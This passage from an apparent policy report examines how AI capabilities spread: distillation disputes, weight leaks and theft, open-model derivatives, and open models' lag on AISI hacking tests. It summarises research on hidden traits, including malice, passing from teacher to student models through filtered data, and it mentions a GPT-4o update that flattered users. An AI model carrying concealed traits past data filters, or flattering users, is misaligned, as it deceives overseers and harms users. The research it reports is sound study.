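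The 2023 and 2025 results don't really conflict. R1's samples contained its full reasoning, whereas ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly showed the student model what a good answer looked like, with little about how to reach one. DeepSeek had also filtered R1's samples, which came to around 4 billion tokens by Ho's calculation, over 25 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. The Qwen models had probably also been trained on a lot of mathematics beforehand.

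The evidence for Ho's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold is mixed. On MATH, models distilled from R1 match models that took at least hundreds of times as much pre-training compute, but on GPQA Diamond the saving is only several-fold. Ho finds such a large difference suspicious and looks for distilled models that keep about 95% of the original's performance across many kinds of test. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of how its developers made it. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer weights than the originals. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of remembered facts.

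Using fewer tokens isn't the same as using fewer weights, and neither saving converts neatly into computing power, as Ho admits. The estimate of a "several-fold" saving is a reasonable guess, but not much more. It also covers only the student model, and someone still has to train the teacher, so a developer can use this method to catch up much more easily than to take the lead.

### Safeguards and hidden traits

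Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published seven months later, states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer at all.

Safeguards that run on the service don't carry over to a student model trained on its answers. Trained refusals can carry over, because the student imitates whatever is in the answers. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers became less toxic as they learned to imitate its style. But a developer that wants coding skill will send coding prompts, and few of the answers will be refusals, so its student will refuse mainly what the developer separately trains it to refuse.

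Distillation can also train a model to behave in ways the teacher's developer never wanted. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation from a frontier model could help a student model towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the answers contained little about either subject. The company attributes this to the student learning general reasoning, which is useful for nearly everything. If this is right, refusing to answer questions on dangerous topics does less to stop these capabilities from spreading than one would hope.

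A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. This student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Another teacher had become malicious after training on insecure code. The team removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output, but its students still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

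The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, even in ways unrelated to those outputs.

Later studies differ on how robust this transfer is. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a few tokens at which teachers with different biases would have written different things. Masking those tokens mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to ordinary-looking answers and passed traits between different models, even after another model had paraphrased every example.

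According to the original finding, a Qwen model trained on Claude's outputs should be fairly unlikely to pick up Claude's hidden traits, because the two models have different origins. The risk is higher in open-weight communities, because the effect is strongest between two derivatives of the same model, and people there often train one on the other's outputs.

### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

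OpenAI was investigating DeepSeek for distillation in early 2025. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so by its account the companies went through resellers. It said they mostly wanted to copy Claude's abilities in coding, tool use and carrying out long tasks.

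Later reports gave larger numbers. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter dated 10 June in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives the new figure for Moonshot.

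| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before late February 2026 | February |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | before late February 2026 | February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | before late February 2026 | February |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September |
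| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as the work of its own model, Kimi, and kept the exchanges for training. Some of the conversations that Chinese developers passed on contained names, email addresses and company data. If this is true, some customers unknowingly used Claude, and their private data became training material.

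Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an April warning from the White House official Michael Kratsios that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory on the subject, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and conclude that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

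Responding to similar accusations earlier about Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026). In its reply to the advisory, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called the charge baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry called the accusations smears, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP.

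Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. This proves that some distillation took place, so a blanket denial can't be right, but it doesn't prove distillation on an industrial scale or through fake accounts. Chinese officials were less absolute in private talks in July. They defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no commitments.

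The ministry also accused American companies of extensively distilling Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. One case doesn't show that the practice is extensive, and Sequoia Capital notes that Thinking Machines could do this legally because Kimi K2.5 is an open model. Distillation also happens between American developers. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to an OpenAI statement reported in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026).

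The charge of double standards therefore has some merit against anyone who objects to distillation itself, but much less against the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Stealing payment details to open an account would be a crime whatever the customer did with the answers.

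### How well the American advisory holds up

The agencies say that Chinese companies distilled American models, and they also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the answers but are weak evidence of how much the answers improved their models. Measuring that improvement would require training the same model with and without the answers.

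Lambert's estimates are much lower. In February, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, together came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. That was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens, but Lambert did not consider it a crucial factor.

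The later accusations weaken the part of this argument that depends on volume, because it is now hard to claim that the Chinese companies collected too little data to matter. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, although some of these were never training data because Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant.

A better objection is that fine-tuning is followed by reinforcement learning, in which the student has to practise on its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. In Lambert and Brand's July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert puts the final run of one American developer at 20 to 40 million attempts. Having a top closed model grade that many would be extremely expensive and slow. Reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final ability than it used to, so the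 share that comes from copied answers has probably fallen.

The answers are also harder to use than the accusers suggest. Lambert reports that researchers have repeatedly failed to improve open reasoning datasets by switching to the strongest available teacher model. One of the best datasets still uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model, and nobody knows why it works so well. Lambert and Brand add that if distillation alone were enough, anyone could catch up with Kimi K3 or Z.AI's GLM-5.2 by training on their answers. K3 had been out for about a week when they made this argument, so it was partly a prediction, but it is a good test of the agencies' claim.

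Others close to the subject disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that frontier answers give a model an excellent start in reasoning, but that losing them would not greatly hamper Chinese developers. Ho's view is closest to that of the agencies, since Ho finds distillation the most convincing of the ways a poorer developer could keep up, but Ho also notes that the student's developer still needs its own reinforcement learning.

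Most of these people have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells the model in question and wants strict export controls on chips, while Lambert builds open models and opposes restrictions on distillation. The evidence so far suggests that distillation helps Chinese developers significantly, especially when they enter a field where American models are well ahead, but no one has shown that it is the "critical core."

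The agencies also state that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the models on the list existed.

| Model on the agencies' list | Released | First DeepSeek version that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023, 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update (March 2025) |
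| Gemini 2.5 previews | spring 2025 | R1 update (28 May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The list also has a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI never used. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.

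Later versions explain part of this. If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list for one version or another. But the claim can't be true as written, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out well after the agencies' stated period ended in mid-2025, and DeepSeek released no new version of R1 after May. The gaps would also have to be longer than the table suggests, since a developer needs weeks to collect answers and train on them. Perhaps the agencies had records of DeepSeek using American models over a longer period and linked all of that use to its two best-known products.

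The agencies' list leaves only GPT-4 and GPT-4o as possible teachers for the original R1, and neither is a reasoning model. The obvious teacher would have been o1, which the agencies don't list. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek at the time of taking the reasoning of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek may still have collected answers, but the advisory is poor evidence about how it built R1.

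The agencies' claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is possible. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and Anthropic reports one case of illicit distillation from its newest class of models. But five weeks would have left time for little more than late fine-tuning, and Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot's list of teacher models also includes GPT-oss-20b, but training on that model's answers was hardly an attack, because OpenAI released its weights under a licence that allows almost any use.

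### How to tell whether one model learned from another

The best evidence is a developer's own account, such as Alibaba's paper or Musk's testimony. Without one, investigators have to work from traces.

Anthropic bases its accusations on account records. It matched network data and request details to particular developers and, in DeepSeek's case, to individual researchers. MiniMax also behaved in ways that are unusual for ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, and the timing of the campaign fitted MiniMax's public product plans.

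Records of this kind can show who asked for answers, but not what they did with them. A company may be testing a rival's model or using it to write software, as Alibaba and MiniMax also did, according to their accusers. Identifying who sent a request is also difficult, because resellers mix the traffic of many customers. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts it had linked to Alibaba. The records are private, so outsiders mostly have to take the accuser's word.

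One sign that a model was trained on another model's answers is that it gives the wrong name for itself, which anyone can check. Chinese models have sometimes introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's answers, since a student model picks up phrases that recur in them. The wrong name is suggestive, but a model could also have learned it from chatbot transcripts on the web or from a public dataset whose makers had used Claude. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, the "Kimi" in a conversation may actually have been Claude, a possibility that testing downloaded weights rules out. A model that gives the right name may still have been trained on another model's answers, because developers can easily replace one name with another in the training data.

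Statistical fingerprints are harder to remove. To find them, an analyst lists the words and phrases each model uses unusually often, and a program arranges the models in a family tree by how much their lists overlap. Ho notes that someone looking at one such tree could conclude that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Ho isn't sure how much to make of this, having also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have learned from DeepSeek's.

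One problem is that the program will draw a tree for any set of models, whether or not one of them learned from another. Two models can sound alike because they were trained on the same teacher model's answers, because their developers bought data from the same supplier, or because they were trained on the same web pages, which now contain a lot of chatbot text. Similarity also doesn't show which model learned from the other. Release dates help with that, but only if the older model hasn't changed since its release, and hosted models often change.

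A watermark avoids most of these problems. The provider uses a secret key to bias its model's choice of words so slightly that readers don't notice, but a statistical test using the key can detect it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a student model trained on watermarked text inherits a faint version of the pattern. With access to the student's weights, they could detect it with high confidence even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Coincidence and shared web data can't easily explain a match with a secret key. However, the match can't show whether the developer collected the answers itself or got them from someone else's dataset, and the method works only if the provider was already watermarking its answers when they were collected.

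## Release, leak and theft of model weights

Copying a model's weights reproduces the model exactly, whereas a student model only approximates its teacher. Whoever receives the copy doesn't need training data, failed experiments or an understanding of why the design works. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with either set of weights would have needed only the architecture (the layout of the network) and the computing power to run it. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. It estimated that the computing would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, but this assumes suitable machines and someone skilled enough to use them. Few people have either for a model as large as Kimi K3.

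Developers can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone switch to it. It could also stop offering the old files, which would make them harder to find but wouldn't affect the copies people already had.

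### Open release

Most copies of weights exist because the developer chose to publish them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of leading open language models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Far fewer people were involved, because automated systems often download the same small model repeatedly.

A company that gives away an expensive model usually expects something in return. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba's open releases as an ecosystem and infrastructure strategy. Alibaba publishes Qwen models in many sizes and updates them often, so other developers keep building them into their own products. Those developers may later rent computing from Alibaba's cloud business. A company also probably gives up less revenue by releasing a model that isn't the best on the market.

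Tse and colleagues also list public benefits of open weights, including outside scrutiny, research on a model's internal workings, the ability to run a model on site when sensitive data must stay there, and less dependence on a few companies and countries. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

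Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI), to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, because the safeguards on leading American models blocked the work. This is a good example of the benefit of openness, but the companies that signed the letter also have commercial interests in it. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips to people who run their own models. Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, did not sign.

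A licence sets out what people may do with the weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, make up over 60% of those reported on Hugging Face. These allow almost any use, including commercial use. Google's Gemma licence is stricter. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must also pass on the terms, which forbid uses such as sexual chatbots. Many licences fall in between. The licence of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is nearly identical to MIT's, except for a clause that applies above $10 billion, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

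Licences mostly restrain organisations with lawyers and something to lose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence expressly prohibited this. Meta couldn't cut off such users as it could have with a hosted service, and an American company has little prospect of enforcing a licence against a foreign army.

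In a staged release, the developer gradually widens access and publishes the weights last, so it can reconsider before then. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability had grown faster in training than the company expected. Z.AI's *GLM-5.3* page reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, against 83.8% for Claude Fable 5. It was well behind on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, at 54.4% against 78.0%. Fable 5's scores may understate its ability, since Z.AI tested a version that hands some requests to a weaker model.

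On 14 August 2026 Z.AI said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled conditions. It published them on 25 August, three days early. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise working on AI safety, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

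Tse and colleagues present this release as an example of good practice, but their judgement is not independent, because Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote the framework together. A delay can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tool, though eleven days isn't long for that. Testing during the delay can also reveal a reason not to release the model at all, but Z.AI had announced a deadline before the tests were over, so it evidently expected to go ahead. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after publication.

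Developers can also let only approved people download the weights, as Meta did in 2023. This keeps the number of copies small at first, but every approved person holds a complete model and can pass it on.

### The leaks of LLaMA and miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It granted access case by case to researchers, officials and members of civil society, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook's powerful large language model leaks online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

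gHacks' *Brace for impact* reports that by 4 March, eight days after the announcement, one user had the smallest version, with 7 billion weights, running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. A single high-end gaming card had that much. Meta sent copyright takedown requests, but these were unlikely to work because the files spread by BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others.

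Meta did not deny the leak and defended its practice of sharing models with researchers. In a June letter published by Senator Josh Hawley (2023), US senators asked how Meta had assessed the risks and how it was responding to the model's "unrestrained availability". The following month Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

The miqu leak began on about 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" put the model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. People soon suspected that the model came from Mistral AI, partly because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, the company's best open model, in most early community tests. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better.

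Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by further training Llama 2, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. A watermark may show whose copy leaked, but only after the model is public. By the time Mensch spoke, another user had already converted the leaked copy back to an uncompressed format, which makes fine-tuning easier but can't restore the precision lost in compression.

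The miqu leak came from an outsider who had legitimate access to a copy, and the LLaMA leak very probably did too. No comparable leak of a leading model's weights seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. This may be partly because there are fewer copies that could leak. OpenAI and Anthropic serve customers without giving them the weights, and developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish the weights of many of their models anyway. The largest models are also much bigger than LLaMA, which makes it harder to move a copy out unnoticed.

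### What a thief would have to overcome

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights from a closed developer, including exploiting out-of-date software, stolen passwords or compromised suppliers, bribery, and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used most of these against real organisations. The experts rated how feasible each method would be for five categories of attacker. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weakest categories but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

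RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop the corresponding category of attacker. Level 1 keeps out amateurs. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 3 as protection against organised criminals and insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) says level 5 could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state agencies.

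Weights are in some ways easier to protect than the research behind them. They are a single set of files, often terabytes in size, so an unusual transfer is easier to notice. Few employees need to read the files in full, and a company can let staff use the model through an interface that makes copying hard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give away a research idea. Protecting ideas from the strongest states could require isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work.

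Even so, the leading companies do not appear ready for an attack by a determined state. In December 2026, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. The newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic said that defending against states needed more investment and cooperation with government, while OpenAI said it used several layers of protection. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, Anthropic has postponed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. Accepting such a delay while racing competitors suggests that the company takes the danger seriously.

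The Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. The known cases mostly concern other secrets, or are too vague to interpret:

- American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing over 1,000 files in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working for two Chinese companies. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* lists chip specifications and the software that links thousands of chips for training, but no weights. Ding pleaded not guilty.
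- In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI said officials and data-centre operators had told it of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which somebody stole intellectual property. TIME's *Exclusive Report* names neither the company nor what the thief took, so this may or may not have included weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. A state that stole a frontier model would probably keep the theft secret and share the model with as few people as possible. Only one more group would then have the model, whereas thousands of people had LLaMA within days of its leak. But the state could have the chips and engineers to run the model at full strength, without the safeguards on the developer's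 service.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Once model weights are public, however they got out, people usually modify them. When people upload a derivative to Hugging Face, they can name the model it came from, and Hugging Face uses these labels to link models into a family tree.

GLM-5.3's page lists 37 compressed versions but only three fine-tuned ones, as expected, since few people can afford to train a model with 753 billion weights. IBM's smaller Granite 3.1 had a deeper family tree, starting with 18 models made directly from it, five fine-tuned and 13 compressed. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, were used to make further models, but through them the tree grew to five generations and 147 models.

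Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata, such as licence, language and task labels, of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. To compare two models, they counted the terms in each one's metadata, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated a similarity score. The score is 0 if the models share no terms and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. They compared only fine-tuned models, because compressed models and adapters (small add-on files that change how a model behaves) are seldom used to make further models.

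Models from the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. However, two children of the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its child. If each child changed at random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. The children must therefore be changing in similar ways.

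| Trait | What happened between parent and child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Changed in 15% of cases, usually to a more permissive one |
| Task | Changed in 23% of cases |
| Languages | Fewer listed, with a strong drift towards English |
| Documentation | About half as long, and often generated automatically |

When a model derived from a Gemma-licensed model carries a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain none of Google's restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal trouble. The same pattern could arise if people pick a familiar licence without reading the original model's. An uploader can't cancel Google's conditions by changing the licence label, so many people who download these models may be breaking terms they have never seen.

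An important limitation of the study is that it compares descriptions of models, not the models themselves. A child model whose page lists only English may still answer in its parent's other languages, because fine-tuning rarely erases everything a model has learned. Sibling models may also look alike partly because their makers used the same software, which fills in some labels and documentation automatically. A child model certainly inherits the weights it started from, including any flaws in them.

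Most derivatives now come from a few model families. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading language models and counted new derivatives, excluding those with five or fewer downloads and copies only repackaged for home computers. Hugging Face publishes broader totals, and Constellation Research summarised its August 2026 report.

| Count | Alibaba's Qwen | Meta's Llama | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
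| Hugging Face, total in mid-2025 | over 113,000 | 27,000 | not given |
| Lambert and Brand, share of new derivatives in February 2026 | 69% | 11% | about 10% |
| Constellation Research, total in August 2026 | 151,448 | about 32,000 | 82,506 |

Llama was still the most popular base for new derivatives in August 2024, when Meta's share peaked at 44%. Qwen's share was 1% in January 2024, but by February 2026 it accounted for almost all of the Chinese developers' combined 70%. DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, but it has few derivatives, probably because its best-known models are too large for most people to fine-tune.

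The two totals for Qwen are hard to reconcile. They differ by about 38,000, but Constellation Research reports 180 to 210 new derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, which alone would add at least that many. Qwen must also have gained derivatives in the second half of 2025, so Hugging Face probably counted differently the second time. Google's high total may include derivatives of much older models, which Lambert and Brand left out. All these counts miss derivatives whose uploaders didn't name the parent model.

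The finding that Qwen is well ahead doesn't depend on such details. Qwen's lead means that a flaw in one popular Qwen model could turn up in thousands of derivatives. Alibaba could publish a fix, but each derivative would keep the flaw until its maker rebuilt it.

### Two hard cases for the word "open"

Mistral never released miqu, but Mensch didn't demand its removal. His only request on the Hugging Face page was that the poster "might consider attribution". Anyone could download the weights, which is what matters for diffusion, but Mistral had not licensed them. A company that built a product on miqu would therefore have risked Mistral changing its mind, though this made almost no difference to a hobbyist running the model at home.

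Conversely, a developer may deliberately publish a model under a licence that forbids most uses, such as anything commercial. The model is still open-weight, since the licence doesn't stop anyone from downloading, running or altering the files, but it isn't open source by the usual definition, which requires permission to use the software for any purpose. Derivatives can also be labelled without the restriction. Laufer and colleagues found some models under a Creative Commons licence barring commercial use whose derivatives had licences allowing it.

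A law-abiding business would be safer paying for a closed model than using either of these, but a fraudster could use both and would lose nothing by ignoring the terms.

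## How many months the spread takes

Someone who wants a closed model's abilities without the safeguards on its service can wait for an open-weight model that is just as good. Estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones in 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months. They vary partly because open models are further behind at some tasks than at others, and partly because researchers use different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

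### Defining the lag

Take a test and some score on it, s. Let C(s) be the date when a closed model first scored at least s, and O(s) the date when an open-weight model first did. The lag at that score is:

lag(s) = O(s) − C(s)

OpenAI's o1-preview set new records on several tests when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model to reach some of the same scores, on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months. Some earlier lags were much longer, such as the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

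The formula doesn't specify which dates to use. The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available to the day the open model's weights go online. By that rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights went online on 4 November 2026, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September. Moonshot's API customers had already been using K3.1 Pro for twelve days, so counting to the start of API access instead gives 52 days.

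These backward-looking figures measure how long ago closed models first reached the level that open models have reached now. People usually want to know when open models will reach the level of today's best closed model. Nobody can measure that yet, because O(s) for today's best score is still in the future.

For scores that closed models reached recently, averaging the known lags makes open models look too fast, because it leaves out the scores that open models have not yet matched. Suppose closed models reach ten new scores at the start of January, and by the start of July open models have matched four of them, after an average of five months. The other six lags are all longer than six months, so the average for all ten must be more than 5.6 months and could be far more.

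Even the backward-looking figure grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro's figure had risen from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. An average over all the days in a period is therefore higher than an average over only the days when open models came out.

### Four months on short tasks, seven on long ones

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The strongest open model it tested was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, whose weights came out on 16 June.

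One set of tests had 70 short tasks, each checking a particular skill such as breaking a cipher or attacking a website. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

- 18 for someone technical who knows little about security
- 25 for an apprentice with one to three years' experience
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years
- 8 for an expert with more than ten

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, at all four levels of difficulty. That is a lag of a little over four months. GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

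The other tests were simulated computer networks in which the model had to carry out a whole attack without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so its lag was just under seven months.

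Long attacks require a model to keep to a plan and recover from its mistakes, so it makes sense that an open model would be further behind on them. But AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it couldn't plan far enough ahead or because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step. If it lacked the skill, one hard step might account for much of the difference between four months and seven. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer networks. The networks also have no defenders, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting whether an attack on a real company would work.

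DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model in the tests, was five months behind the frontier on the short tasks. In the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then, so it must have been more than seven months behind on that test.

The open models were also cheaper than the closed models they matched:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open model |
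|---|---|---|
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Average short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

These are the developers' list prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. The figures for short tasks cover only tasks that both models solved every time, which leaves out the hardest ones. V4-Pro's $1.19 paid for a worse attack than Opus's $85. Still, V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on easy tasks, which would matter a lot to anyone planning thousands of attempts.

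### Combining many tests into one scale

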